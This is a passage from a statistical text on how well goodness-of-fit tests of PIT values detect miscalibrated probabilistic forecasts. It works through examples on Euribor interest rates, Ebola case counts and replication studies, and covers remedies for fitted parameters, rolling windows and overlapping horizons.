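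Errors in a forecast's shape take more observations to detect than errors in its width. Formenti and colleagues simulated outcomes from Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails, and scaled it so that its variance matched the forecast's. Even with 150 outcomes, A² did not reject every sample, whereas it did when the outcomes were normal but had a different variance from the forecast. They point out that the forecast's mean and variance are correct here, so the error shows only in the higher moments, which are harder to estimate precisely from a sample.

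Guchenko used t distributions without rescaling them. With five degrees of freedom, the outcomes have fat tails and are also about 1.3 times as spread out as forecast. The Anderson-Darling test rejected 14 per cent of samples of 10, 20 per cent of samples of 50 and 31 per cent of samples of 100. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected 6, 6 and 7 per cent, barely more than its false-alarm rate. The largest true gap is only 0.03, so by the earlier calculation the gap alone would reach the critical value only with about 2,000 outcomes.

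### The best any test could do

Some of this weakness comes from the tests and some from having so few outcomes. The *Neyman-Pearson lemma* lets us separate the two. It states that, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the most power against a specific alternative rejects the forecast when the likelihood ratio is large. This ratio compares how probable the observed outcomes are under the alternative with how probable they are under the forecast.

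In the normal example, with errors z measured in forecast standard deviations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

½(1 − 1/s²) Σz² − n ln s.

For any spread ratio above 1 it rises with the sum of the squared errors, so the best test against overconfidence rejects when that sum is too large. The tester doesn't need to know how overconfident the forecaster is. For a calibrated forecaster the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, whose 5 per cent critical value is 18.3 for ten outcomes. If the true spread ratio is s, the sum is s² times a chi-squared variable, and the power is the probability that such a variable exceeds the critical value divided by s². Against forecasts that are too wide, the best test rejects when the sum is too small. These are the resulting rejection rates, in per cent, for a tester who decided in advance which direction to look in:

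| Spread ratio | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 89 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 2/3 | 24 | 46 | 78 | 99 |
| 1.2 | 17 | 24 | 35 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 43 | 62 | 83 | 99 |
| 2 | 74 | 92 | 99 | over 99 |

No test at the 5 per cent level can beat these figures. With five outcomes and a spread ratio of 1.5, the forecaster passes even the best test 57 per cent of the time, which means that much of the difficulty at that sample size comes from having too little data. A 20 per cent error in the forecast's width is still hard to detect with 50 outcomes.

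The standard tests detect miscalibration much less often than the best possible test. At a ratio of 1.5 and ten outcomes, the best test rejects 62 per cent of forecasters, the Anderson-Darling test 33 per cent and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test 13 per cent. The gap is larger when forecasts are too wide. At a ratio of 0.5 and ten outcomes, the Anderson-Darling test rejects only 1 per cent of forecasters, even though the outcomes contain enough evidence of underconfidence for a test based on the sum of squares to reject 89 per cent.

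Even with more data, the standard tests can have much less power than the best possible test. Covington and Miller (2025), in *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics*, constructed six distributions on the range from 0 to 1, each with a local bump or gap, and drew 100,000 samples of 200 values from each. A likelihood-ratio test based on the true distribution rejected uniformity in essentially every sample. The Anderson-Darling test rejected it in 21 to 84 per cent of samples, depending on where the bump or gap was, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in 11 to 59 per cent. The likelihood-ratio test had an unrealistic advantage, because nobody checking real forecasts knows the true distribution, and a test meant to detect every possible error will have less power against any particular one.

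### How much one outcome can reveal

If g is the true density of an outcome and f is the forecast density, an outcome y adds ln g(y) − ln f(y) to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The average of this quantity when outcomes follow g is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the evidence per outcome.

The PIT density at u = F(y) is also g(y)/f(y), so its logarithm has the same average, and the divergence is the same on the 0-to-1 scale as in the original units. Wu and Griffin credit this identity to 2007 papers by Bao and co-authors and by Hall and Mitchell, which built on a 2001 result by Berkowitz. The transform therefore loses no evidence, and the best test on PIT values is as powerful as the best test on the original temperatures. The weakness of D and A² comes from how they summarise the PIT values.

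For a normal forecast with spread ratio s the divergence is ½(s² − 1 − ln s²). Its exponential is the factor by which one typical outcome multiplies the likelihood ratio. A convenient target is a ratio of 20. A calibrated forecaster's likelihood ratio averages 1, so it can reach 20 at most one time in twenty, and a tester who rejects there has a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. Dividing ln 20 by the divergence gives the number of outcomes it typically takes:

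| Error in the forecast | Divergence | Factor per outcome | Outcomes to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio 0.5 | 0.318 | 1.37 | 9 |
| Spread ratio 2/3 | 0.128 | 1.14 | 23 |
| Spread ratio 1.2 | 0.038 | 1.04 | 80 |
| Spread ratio 1.5 | 0.220 | 1.25 | 14 |
| Spread ratio 2 | 0.807 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Right variance, fat tails (t, 5 degrees of freedom) | 0.047 | 1.05 | 64 |

These figures are rough and slightly overstate the number of outcomes needed, since the best 5 per cent test usually needs a likelihood ratio lower than 20. For ratios near 1, the divergence is close to (s − 1)², so detecting an error half as large takes about four times as many outcomes. The fat-tailed case provides about as little evidence per outcome as a 20 per cent error in width, which fits the slow progress in Formenti's simulations.

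The table also shows that part of the asymmetry between overconfidence and underconfidence is real. An outcome from a forecaster who is too narrow by a factor of 1.5 carries nearly twice as much evidence as one from a forecaster who is too wide by the same factor. The standard tests exaggerate this difference greatly. Three errors that are almost equally visible to the best test fare quite differently under the others, as these percentages rejected for ten outcomes show:

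| Error in the forecast | Divergence | Best one-sided test | Anderson-Darling | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 47 | 33 | 27 |
| Spread ratio 1.4 | 0.144 | 50 | 25 | 11 |
| Spread ratio 0.7 | 0.102 | 38 | 1 | 4 |

Wu and Griffin also interpret the divergence in terms of the *log score*, a common way to score a probabilistic forecast by the logarithm of the density it gave to what happened. On average, a miscalibrated forecaster's log score falls short of the true distribution's by exactly the divergence. The errors that take longest to detect therefore also lower the score least per forecast, though the losses can add up for someone who relies on the forecasts for years. A forecaster of annual inflation with a spread ratio of 1.2 loses an average of only 0.038 a year, but it would typically take about 80 years of outcomes to build up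 a likelihood ratio of 20 against the forecaster.

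## Three forecast evaluations with few outcomes: interest rates, Ebola cases and replication studies

Bank analysts checking an interest-rate model, epidemiologists reviewing their Ebola forecasts and statisticians predicting the results of replication studies have all run uniformity tests on small sets of PIT values, with between 5 and 73 outcomes. In each case the reader has to judge how strongly a passed test supports calibration.

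### Interest rates at five dates

Euribor is the rate at which euro-area banks lend to one another. Formenti and colleagues tested a standard model's forecasts of the six-month rate, made two years ahead. The data begin in 1999, the model needs three years of them before its first forecast, and they wanted forecast periods that didn't overlap. That left five dates. For each date they ran the model 3,000 times and compared the simulated rates with the actual one (all in per cent):

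| Date | Lowest simulated | Average simulated | Highest simulated | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2004 | 2.061 | 3.374 | 5.515 | 2.211 |
| 22 December 2006 | 1.296 | 2.343 | 3.753 | 3.829 |
| 19 December 2008 | 2.250 | 3.499 | 4.985 | 2.763 |
| 17 December 2010 | 1.855 | 3.318 | 5.357 | 1.045 |
| 14 December 2012 | 0.164 | 1.257 | 4.844 | 0.169 |

In 2006 the actual interest rate was above every simulated value, in 2010 it was below every one, and in 2012 it was only just above the lowest. If the model were calibrated, two or more of five outcomes would fall outside the range of 3,000 simulations about four times in a million. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the Anderson-Darling test and Formenti's modified Anderson-Darling test all rejected the model, so five outcomes can be enough to detect an error this large.

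They then multiplied the model's volatility, which sets the width of its forecasts, by 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 3, and reran the tests on the same five rates. A² and D still rejected the model at 2.5 but accepted it at 2.75. The modified test, which they designed to penalize overly narrow forecasts more heavily, accepted it only at 3.

This doesn't show that 2.75 is the right multiple. Both statistics fell below their critical values somewhere between 2.5 and 2.75, so 2.75 is close to the smallest multiple that passes both tests. The tests also set no upper limit, and a multiple of 10 or 100 would have passed too. If the forecasts were so wide that all five rates fell at the median, D would be 0.5 and A² would be 1.93, below the 5 per cent critical values for five outcomes of 0.563 and about 2.5.

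The simulated extremes allow a rough estimate of the ratio of the actual spread to the forecast spread. In this model the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed, and the lowest and highest of 3,000 normal draws usually lie about 7 standard deviations apart. On that basis, the five actual rates were 3.0 standard deviations below the forecast median, 3.3 above, 2.0 below, 7.6 below and 3.9 below. If the forecasts were centred correctly, the best estimate of the ratio is 4.4, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 11. More than half of the sum of squares used in that estimate comes from the 2010 rate, which was 7.6 standard deviations below the median.

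Widening the forecasts may also be the wrong correction. Four of the five rates were below the average forecast, and Formenti and colleagues note that moving the mean could have captured the actual rates as well as raising the volatility could. The period included the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, and they say any interest-rate model would have performed poorly after it. Four rates on the same side is weak evidence of bias, because even correctly centred forecasts have a 3/8 chance of at least four of five outcomes falling on one side. Five outcomes can be enough to show that the model was wrong, but too few to show whether its mean or its volatility should change.

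Regulators accept this limit on long-range checks. In *Sound practices for backtesting counterparty credit risk models* (2010), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, doesn't necessarily expect tests over long horizons to give statistically significant results. It asks only that they give some insight into whether the predictions are reasonable. It also warns that overlapping forecast periods enlarge the sample but don't necessarily make it easier to tell a good model from a bad one.

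### Weekly Ebola forecasts

The Ebola epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone lasted 27 weeks, and Funk and colleagues had forecasts from the third week on. This gave them 25 − m outcomes for forecasts m weeks ahead, so 24 at one week and 21 at four. Each week they fitted a model of disease transmission to the case counts, and they compared 16 ways of projecting it forward. These differed, for example, in whether they added random noise to the projections and whether they kept the transmission rate fixed or let it drift.

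The Ebola evaluation used the p-value of the Anderson-Darling test as a calibration score. Because case counts are whole numbers, it used randomised PIT values and averaged the p-value over ten randomisations. A p-value of at least 0.1 meant no evidence of miscalibration, one between 0.01 and 0.1 meant some evidence, and one of 0.01 or less meant good evidence. The 0.1 threshold is stricter than the usual 0.05, which is sensible with so few outcomes. However, it fails one calibrated forecaster in ten.

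| Variant | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best (no noise, fixed transmission rate) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Published during the epidemic (noise, fixed transmission rate) | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The variant the team had published during the epidemic failed at every horizon. Funk and colleagues write that if they had tracked calibration at the time, they would have noticed this and switched to a better variant.

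The best variant's calibration seems to have worsened steadily with the forecast horizon, although its p-values suggest that it was calibrated up to two weeks ahead and not at three. The paper's measure of bias is close to 1 minus twice the average PIT value, and it was 0.13, 0.20 and 0.30 at one, two and three weeks. The average PIT values were therefore about 0.43, 0.40 and 0.35, which means the model predicted too many cases at all three horizons. For a calibrated forecaster with 23 independent outcomes, the average PIT value has a standard deviation of 0.06 around 0.5, so the three averages are about 1.1, 1.7 and 2.4 standard deviations too low. The p-value crossed 0.1 between the second and third weeks without any abrupt change in the forecasts.

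If the forecasts and outcomes were normal with the right spread, an average PIT value of 0.40 would correspond to a bias of about 0.36 standard deviations. With 23 outcomes, even a test of the average error alone would miss a bias of that size about 60 per cent of the time. We would therefore expect a p-value like the 0.14 at two weeks from a moderately biased forecast. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that good calibration "was achievable" one or two weeks ahead. This claim is stronger than the paper's own caveat about its p-values, which also says that choosing a model requires other indicators of quality.

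Those other indicators favoured a simple time-series model that did not represent how Ebola spreads. Its calibration p-values were 0.1, 0.03 and 0.02 at one, two and three weeks. On the ranked probability score, which reflects both calibration and sharpness and is better when lower, it tied with the best transmission variant at one week (31 each) and did better at two weeks (43 against 50) and three weeks (53 against 81). Its forecasts were also about half as wide at two weeks. Funk and colleagues recommend discarding miscalibrated models first and then choosing among the rest by score. Applied strictly to the two-week forecasts, this rule discards the time-series model despite its better score, because its p-value was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the transmission variant. In small samples the Anderson-Darling test rarely rejects forecasts for being too wide, so ranking models by its p-value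 tends to favour wide forecasts.

### Ranking models by p-value

The p-value is a poor measure of how miscalibrated a forecast is, because it also depends on the number of outcomes. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) reports a simulation of yes-or-no forecasts in which p-values from a calibration test fell as the sample grew for every kind of forecaster except the well-calibrated ones, even though the forecasters did not change.

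The same happens with A². For a normal forecaster with a spread ratio of 1.5, the average values of A² calculated earlier correspond to p-values of about 0.10 with 5 outcomes, 0.07 with 10 and 0.005 with 50. On the Ebola thresholds, the forecaster would go from the edge of "no evidence" of miscalibration to "good evidence" only because there were more outcomes to test.

Comparing forecasters with different numbers of outcomes can be badly misleading. On the earlier figures, a forecaster with a spread ratio of 1.2 and 123 outcomes would rank about equal by p-value to one with a ratio of 1.5 and 14 outcomes.

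The Ebola comparison mostly avoids this problem, since all the variants at a given horizon had the same outcomes. The difference between 24 and 21 outcomes is too small to explain the fall in p-values from one horizon to the next, and having fewer outcomes would tend to raise them anyway. But even with equal samples, small differences in p-values mean little. A calibrated forecaster's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two perfectly calibrated models might score 0.9 and 0.2. At one week, the best Ebola variant scored 0.26 and its closest rival 0.28, and Funk and colleagues chose between them by looking at all the horizons.

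### Predicting whether experiments will replicate

In a replication study, researchers repeat a published experiment to see whether they get the same result. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, collected four large replication projects and forecast the effect size each replication would find, using only the original result and the two sample sizes. Each forecast was a normal distribution.

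Their naive method centred the forecast on the original effect. A second method shrank the effect towards zero, more strongly when the original evidence was weak, because published effects tend to be exaggerated. A third widened the forecast to allow for real differences between the two experiments, and a fourth did both. They ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the PIT values and also combined four other calibration tests, which use the forecasts' scores, into a single p-value. The table gives that combined p-value for the simplest and the most elaborate method, together with the 5 per cent critical value of D at each sample size:

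| Project | Replications | Critical value of D | Combined p-value, naive | Combined p-value, shrunk and widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 18 | 0.31 | 0.013 | 0.79 |
| Social sciences | 21 | 0.29 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Experimental philosophy | 31 | 0.24 | 0.0005 | 0.66 |
| Psychology | 73 | 0.16 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The psychology project is by far the largest, and all four methods failed there. Pawel and Held note that its size gave the tests more power to detect miscalibration. For example, D must reach 0.31 to reject calibration in economics but only about half that in psychology.

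The interval coverage shows the effect of sample size more clearly. In psychology, the best method's 95 per cent intervals contained 88 per cent of the replication results, so they missed 9 of 73. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least that many about 1 per cent of the time. In economics, which had 18 replications, nearly the same coverage would have meant 2 misses, and a calibrated forecaster would miss at least that many 23 per cent of the time.

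Sample size can't explain all the test results. The social sciences project had only three more replications than the economics project, but its forecasts did far worse. The naive method's 95 per cent intervals contained about 70 per cent of the results or fewer in both psychology and the social sciences, compared with 83 or 84 per cent in economics and philosophy. Pawel and Held suggest that how the studies were selected may have contributed. The social sciences project took its original studies from *Nature* and *Science*, which favour novel and exciting findings, whereas the other projects used ordinary journals.

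The rejections in psychology and the social sciences are informative because the errors were large enough to detect. The economics result is harder to interpret. Its p-value of 0.79 is compatible with good forecasts, but with about 20 outcomes even the best possible test fails to detect a spread ratio of 1.2 about two times out of three.

### When there are 100,000 outcomes

With very large samples, the tests reject forecasts for errors too small to matter. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, forecast companies' sales growth from the past growth of similar firms. Their data covered 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019, and each way of choosing similar firms produced between 100,000 and 300,000 PIT values.

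At 100,000 outcomes the 5 per cent critical value of D is 0.0043. A normal forecaster with a spread ratio of 1.018 has a true gap of that size and would fail the test at least half the time, although its 90 per cent intervals would contain 89.4 per cent of outcomes. A bias of about one hundredth of a standard deviation would have the same effect. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says rejection is inevitable with a big enough sample, because real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly.

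Theising and colleagues therefore ignored whether the tests rejected calibration, citing a 1938 warning by Joseph Berkson. They instead used the size of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises statistics to rank the different ways of choosing similar firms. This is reasonable at their sample sizes, because a calibrated forecaster's D averages about 0.003 with 100,000 outcomes, so nearly all of a much larger gap is real misfit. With ten outcomes, chance gaps are so large that the same ranking would be mostly noise.

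They define the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic as D multiplied by the square root of the number of PIT values, so for the same D, a method with 300,000 values gets a statistic 1.7 times as large as one with 100,000. The Cramér-von Mises statistic grows in proportion to the number of values. Dividing out these factors allows a fair comparison of methods with different sample sizes.

### Reporting a non-rejection

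To judge the forecasts, a reader who is told that the Anderson-Darling test did not reject calibration also needs at least the number of outcomes and the test's power against an error that would matter to the people using the forecasts. If no published table covers the case, a simulation like Guchenko's will give the power. That error should come from the forecasts' intended use, because power calculated against the misfit observed in the data mostly restates the p-value.

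An estimate of the error is more useful still. For the ten temperature forecasts, the estimated spread ratio is 1.41. If the forecasts are centred correctly, the chi-squared distribution of the sum of squared errors also gives a 95 per cent interval for the true ratio, which runs from 0.98 to 2.47. A fuller report on them might read:

With ten outcomes, the Anderson-Darling test does not reject calibration (A² = 0.66, p = 0.59). At this sample size, the test detects a spread ratio of 1.5 about a third of the time. The estimated spread ratio is 1.41, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.98 to 2.47.

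The forecasts might therefore be fine, or they might be less than half as wide as they should be.

When the forecasts aren't normal, or when the tester has no particular error in mind, the band around the empirical CDF serves a similar purpose. Its half-width is about 0.61 for the five Euribor forecasts, 0.28 for the two-week Ebola forecasts and 0.16 for the psychology replications. A plot of the Euribor band would have shown that almost any distribution of PIT values could have produced those five points.

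Interval coverage is easier to explain to people unfamiliar with PIT values. Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, evaluated forecasts for Freetown, also in Sierra Leone, with 32 outcomes at each horizon. They treated a uniformity test as optional, noting that its power may be limited in small samples, and reported the number of outcomes with the coverage and typical width of each model's intervals. One month ahead, the 90 per cent intervals of their simplest regression model contained 18 of the 32 outcomes, clearly too few. Those of the model with the best overall score contained 28, or 87.5 per cent, but if the outcomes are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that model's true coverage runs from 71 to 96 per cent.

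### Equivalence testing

An ordinary test assumes that the forecaster is calibrated unless the data contradict it, so a miscalibrated forecaster with few outcomes can pass for lack of evidence. *Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the forecaster. The tester chooses the largest tolerable error, and the null hypothesis is that the forecaster's error is larger. The forecaster passes only if the data reject this hypothesis.

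Suppose that a spread ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 is acceptable. For normal forecasts, the 90 per cent intervals then contain between 81 and 96 per cent of outcomes. The tester runs two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one of the hypothesis that the ratio is 0.8 or less and one that it is 1.25 or more. The forecaster passes only if both hypotheses are rejected, which is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. A forecaster whose true ratio is outside these limits passes at most 5 per cent of the time, however few outcomes there are.

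The ten temperature forecasts fail, since their 90 per cent interval runs from 1.04 to 2.24. No set of ten outcomes could pass, because the interval is too wide to fit between these limits with fewer than 29 outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster needs nearly 90 outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Of the four replication projects, only those in philosophy and psychology had enough studies for a pass to be possible. Failing an equivalence test therefore doesn't prove that forecasts are miscalibrated, since there may be too few outcomes to show that they are good enough.

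Zelvyte and Arnsdorf (2022), in *Bayesian Backtesting for Counterparty Risk Models*, propose a Bayesian version for banks. They object that a bank wants to know the probability that its model is right, which a p-value doesn't give. Their method starts with a prior distribution for the spread ratio, centred on 1, and updates it with each outcome. They accept the model's volatility only if the updated distribution puts at least 95 per cent of its probability within a chosen tolerance of 1. Their default prior puts about 73 per cent within 0.34 of 1, so a model with no track record would not pass with that tolerance.

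They tried this on simulated sets of 50 outcomes. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, the tolerance had to be about 0.34, so a pass showed only that the spread ratio was between 0.66 and 1.34. With 100 outcomes, the tolerance fell to 0.25. The method flagged a true ratio of 1.2 in 58 per cent of the sets of 50, compared with 37 per cent for a chi-square test on three bins.

The prior is the most disputed part of this approach. Critics of Bayesian methods regard it as subjective, and a bank that is very confident in its own model could choose a prior so concentrated around 1 that the model passes with hardly any data. Zelvyte and Arnsdorf reply that the initial choice matters less as outcomes accumulate over successive testing periods. A two-year forecast produces only one independent outcome every two years, so the prior's influence would take decades to fade.

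Both versions also test only the errors that the tester specifies. A forecaster could have the right width but a large bias, or the right mean and variance but the wrong shape. To cover every kind of error, one could require the entire band around the empirical CDF to stay within a set distance of the diagonal, which means that D plus the band's half-width must be below that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a calibrated forecaster typically needs about 500 outcomes to pass. Even that tolerance is loose, since a normal forecaster with a spread ratio of 1.5 has a true gap of 0.097.

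## When the standard critical values are wrong

The standard critical values of D and A² assume that the forecaster commits to a continuous distribution before each outcome, and that a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are independent. Many evaluations violate one of these assumptions. A test that should reject 5 per cent of calibrated forecasters can then reject nearly all of them or almost none, depending on the violation.

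### Parameters fitted to the tested outcomes

Suppose a tester decides that the ten temperature forecasts were too narrow, estimates the right width from the ten errors, and runs the tests again. The errors average zero and have an estimated standard deviation of 1.48 (dividing the sum of squares by nine, as is usual for small samples). Normal forecasts of that width give PIT values from 0.046 to 0.954, a D of 0.057 and an A² of 0.08. The fit looks almost perfect, since no set of ten outcomes can give a D below 0.05, but the tester chose the width to match these same ten errors.

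Fitting removes some of the chance variation that the critical values allow for. If eight of the ten temperatures happen to fall above the forecast medians, an estimated mean moves up with them, and about half the PIT values end up on each side of 0.5. In large samples, fitting the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution reduces the variance of the empirical CDF from u(1−u)/n to

[u(1−u) − φ(z)²(1 + z²/2)] / n,

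where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point with cumulative probability u. At the median the variance falls by 64 per cent. Averaging the reduced variance with the weights in A² gives the mean of A² when the fitted family is correct, and Stephens provides the matching critical values:

| Estimated from the tested outcomes | Average A² | 5 per cent critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.492 |
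| Standard deviation of a normal | 0.87 | 2.323 |
| Mean of a normal | 0.52 | 1.105 |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.787 |
| Mean of an exponential distribution | 0.60 | 1.341 |

These are large-sample values. With ten outcomes and both normal parameters fitted, Stephens's simulated critical value for A² is 0.683. Fitting both parameters lowers the critical value for scaled D from 1.358 to 0.895, so with ten outcomes D itself needs to exceed only 0.26 instead of 0.41.

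A tester who fits both parameters and still uses 2.492 will hardly ever reject anything. Normal data exceed that value less than once in 100,000 tests, and many samples that are far from normal don't reach it either. *Graphical evaluation methodology*, a guide to the R package topmodels, describes PIT values with fitted parameters as approximately uniform if the model is good. That approximation is good enough for looking at a histogram but not for a test, because the variation that fitting removes is as large as the variation the test measures.

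The critical value now depends on the family of distributions, as the exponential row shows, so no single table covers every forecast. For a family without a table, the tester can draw an artificial sample from the fitted distribution, refit the parameters to it, and calculate the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of the results is an approximate critical value.

This problem also affects the Euribor evaluation, because Formenti and colleagues tried every volatility multiple on the same five interest rates. The multiple that passed, 2.75, was therefore partly fitted to the outcomes, so passing the test at the standard critical values is weaker evidence for it than passing on five new rates would be.

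### Forecast distributions estimated from earlier outcomes

Forecasters normally estimate their distributions from earlier data, which avoids this problem but can create the opposite one. Lis studied the simplest case, in which the forecast distribution is a sample of past outcomes. For example, a bank might take its last 252 daily trading results (about a year's worth) and find where each new day's result falls among them. The European Central Bank recommends PIT checks for banks' internal risk models, and Lis's simulations follow its method of interpolating between past results.

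If the bank compares m new results with one fixed sample of n old ones, the PIT values vary because both samples are random, and every PIT value shares the old sample's chance errors. The two variances add, so the empirical CDF has variance u(1−u)(1/m + 1/n) instead of u(1−u)/m. The standard critical values are based on the smaller variance, so the test rejects too often. In Lis's 2,000 simulated evaluations, D was nearly identical to the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between the empirical CDFs of two samples.

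From the large-sample distribution of that statistic, one can calculate how often a nominal 5 per cent test rejects when old and new results come from the same distribution:

| New results compared with one sample of 252 | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 25 | 7% |
| 63 | 10% |
| 126 | 17% |
| 252 | 31% |
| 504 | 57% |

The remedy is to use the two-sample critical value, approximately 1.358·√(1/m + 1/n) for m old and n new results. With 252 of each, it is 0.121, compared with 0.086 in the standard test. More new results can't bring it below about 0.086, because the old sample stays the same size. A normal forecaster with a spread ratio of 1.4 has a true gap of only 0.081, so a year of reference data isn't enough to detect that error reliably.

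Whether the extra rejections are false alarms depends on what the tester wants to know. A distribution estimated from 252 past results is never exactly the true one, and somebody who relies on it for the next two years may want to know that it is wrong. The standard test is appropriate for that purpose. A supervisor who asks whether the bank's results have changed since the reference year needs the two-sample version.

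Econometricians face the same choice with parametric models. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, test the forecasts as issued, with the parameters the forecaster had estimated at the time. Their null hypothesis is that the estimated distribution is the true one, so the standard critical values need no correction for one-step-ahead forecasts. In their basic simulation, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected 4 to 6 per cent of correct forecasts. Their approach also works when the forecaster's method is unknown, as in surveys of professional forecasters, who combine several models with their own judgement.

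This null hypothesis is so strict that, to make it true in the simulations, they had to generate data whose true mean followed the forecaster's estimate. An ordinary forecaster who uses the right model but estimates the mean from the last 40 outcomes violates it slightly, with a spread ratio of about 1.012. Their earlier paper, *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities* (2013), instead tests the model at the parameter values it would reach with unlimited data, and adjusts the critical values for estimation error. The adjustment becomes negligible when the estimation sample is much larger than the set of outcomes under test.

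### Separate samples and rolling windows

Estimation error does much less harm if each forecast has its own independent sample. Many weather, epidemic and interest-rate forecasts are like this because the forecaster runs new simulations each time. A sample that happens to be too high one day has no effect on the next day's sample, so the errors average out. In Lis's simulations with independent samples, the PIT values varied almost exactly as much as they would if the forecaster knew the true distribution.

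Many forecasters use a rolling window, comparing each outcome with the previous n and then moving the window forward by one. Lis found that this makes the PIT values vary too little. The effect was weak when there were few outcomes relative to the window length and strong when the two were similar. In the latter case, D was practically uncorrelated with the D that the true distribution would have given.

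This happens because every outcome enters the calculation twice. An unusually high result adds one high PIT value on its own day. It then stays in the window for the next n days, slightly lowering the PIT values of later results, and these reductions add up to about one full PIT value, which cancels the first effect. For large samples with m no larger than n, the variance of the empirical CDF is 1 − (m/n)²/3 times its standard value for m outcomes. When m equals n, the variance is two-thirds of the value used for the standard table, and a nominal 5 per cent Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects less than 1 per cent of the time. With twice as many outcomes as the window holds, the test practically never rejects.

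Lis doesn't offer a formula for rolling windows, but a tester can simulate the critical value by repeatedly drawing n + m random numbers, applying the same rolling comparison, and recording D. If the PIT values depend only on ranks, the simulation is valid for any continuous distribution. The tester can also compare each outcome with all earlier ones. If the outcomes are independent draws from a single continuous distribution, their ranks among their predecessors are also independent.

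### Overlapping forecast horizons

Many forecasters predict several steps ahead and issue a new forecast before the outcome of the last one is known. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, gives the example of an inflation forecast made in January for July and another made in February for August. Any surprise between February and July affects the errors of both forecasts.

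The error of a forecast made h steps ahead combines the surprises of h periods. Two forecasts issued d periods apart share h − d of these surprises, so even a perfect forecaster's PIT values are dependent up to a lag of h − 1. If each period's surprise has the same variance and shifts the level permanently, as in a random walk, the correlation between the two errors is 1 − d/h. These correlations make the variance of the average error h times what it would be if the errors were independent. A tester who ignores the overlap and tests the average error for bias at the 5 per cent level would wrongly reject a perfect two-month-ahead forecaster 17 per cent of the time and a perfect twelve-month-ahead forecaster 57 per cent. D and A² also reject too often, because the dependence makes the whole empirical CDF vary more.

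Issuing overlapping forecasts more often adds little information. Formenti and colleagues had only five non-overlapping two-year forecasts of Euribor. Monthly forecasts over the same period would have given them 97 PIT values. Under the random-walk assumption, these would have been no more informative about bias than the original five, and about as informative about the width of the forecast distribution as six or seven independent values. The information about width increases slightly because squared errors are less correlated than the errors themselves.

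Funk and colleagues applied the ordinary Anderson-Darling test to the Ebola forecasts at every horizon, although forecasts two or more weeks ahead overlap. If the errors accumulated like a random walk, the average PIT values at one, two and three weeks would be roughly 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 standard deviations too low, instead of the earlier 1.1, 1.7 and 2.4. Much of the apparent loss of calibration at longer horizons could then be due to the overlap, and the p-value of 0.03 at three weeks is probably too small.

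The simplest remedy is to keep only every h-th forecast. With 120 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, this leaves ten. To use the rest, the tester can form twelve sets of ten, one starting in each calendar month, test each set separately, and reject if any of the twelve tests rejects at a level of 5/12 of a per cent. This Bonferroni method keeps the overall rate of false alarms at or below 5 per cent. But D must then exceed 0.53 in at least one set, compared with 0.41 for a single test of ten forecasts, and Rossi and Sekhposyan warn that the method may have low power.

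#### Knüppel's moment test

Knüppel's test keeps all the forecasts and allows for the dependence. It rescales each PIT value to y = √12·(u − ½), which for a calibrated forecaster has mean 0 and variance 1. The averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ should then be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Using the average alone, the statistic is

n·(average of y)² / ω²,

where ω² is the *long-run variance*, the variance of y plus twice the sum of its covariances with its own later values. Positive dependence raises ω² and so lowers the statistic. With all four moments, a matrix of long-run variances and covariances takes the place of ω². In large samples the critical values come from the ordinary chi-squared table, with one degree of freedom for each moment.

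He simulated correct forecasts 200,000 times per setting, with 50 to 1,000 outcomes and various amounts of dependence. At a nominal 5 per cent level, the recommended version of the test, which uses four moments and treats the odd and even moments as uncorrelated, rejected 0.4 to 7.3 per cent of these forecasts. The rejection rates were much further from 5 per cent when he first converted the PIT values to normal variables, a common step in economics. With 200 outcomes, the four-moment tests rejected 13 to 35 per cent of correct forecasts after this conversion.

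A correct false-alarm rate doesn't bring back the lost information. The next table gives the test's power, in per cent, against normal forecasts with a spread ratio of 1.5, after Knüppel adjusted the critical values so that exactly 5 per cent of correct forecasts failed:

| Dependence between successive errors | 50 outcomes | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Typical of two-step-ahead forecasts | 26 | 74 | 99 | 100 |
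| Strong and long-lasting (correlation 0.9) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 62 |

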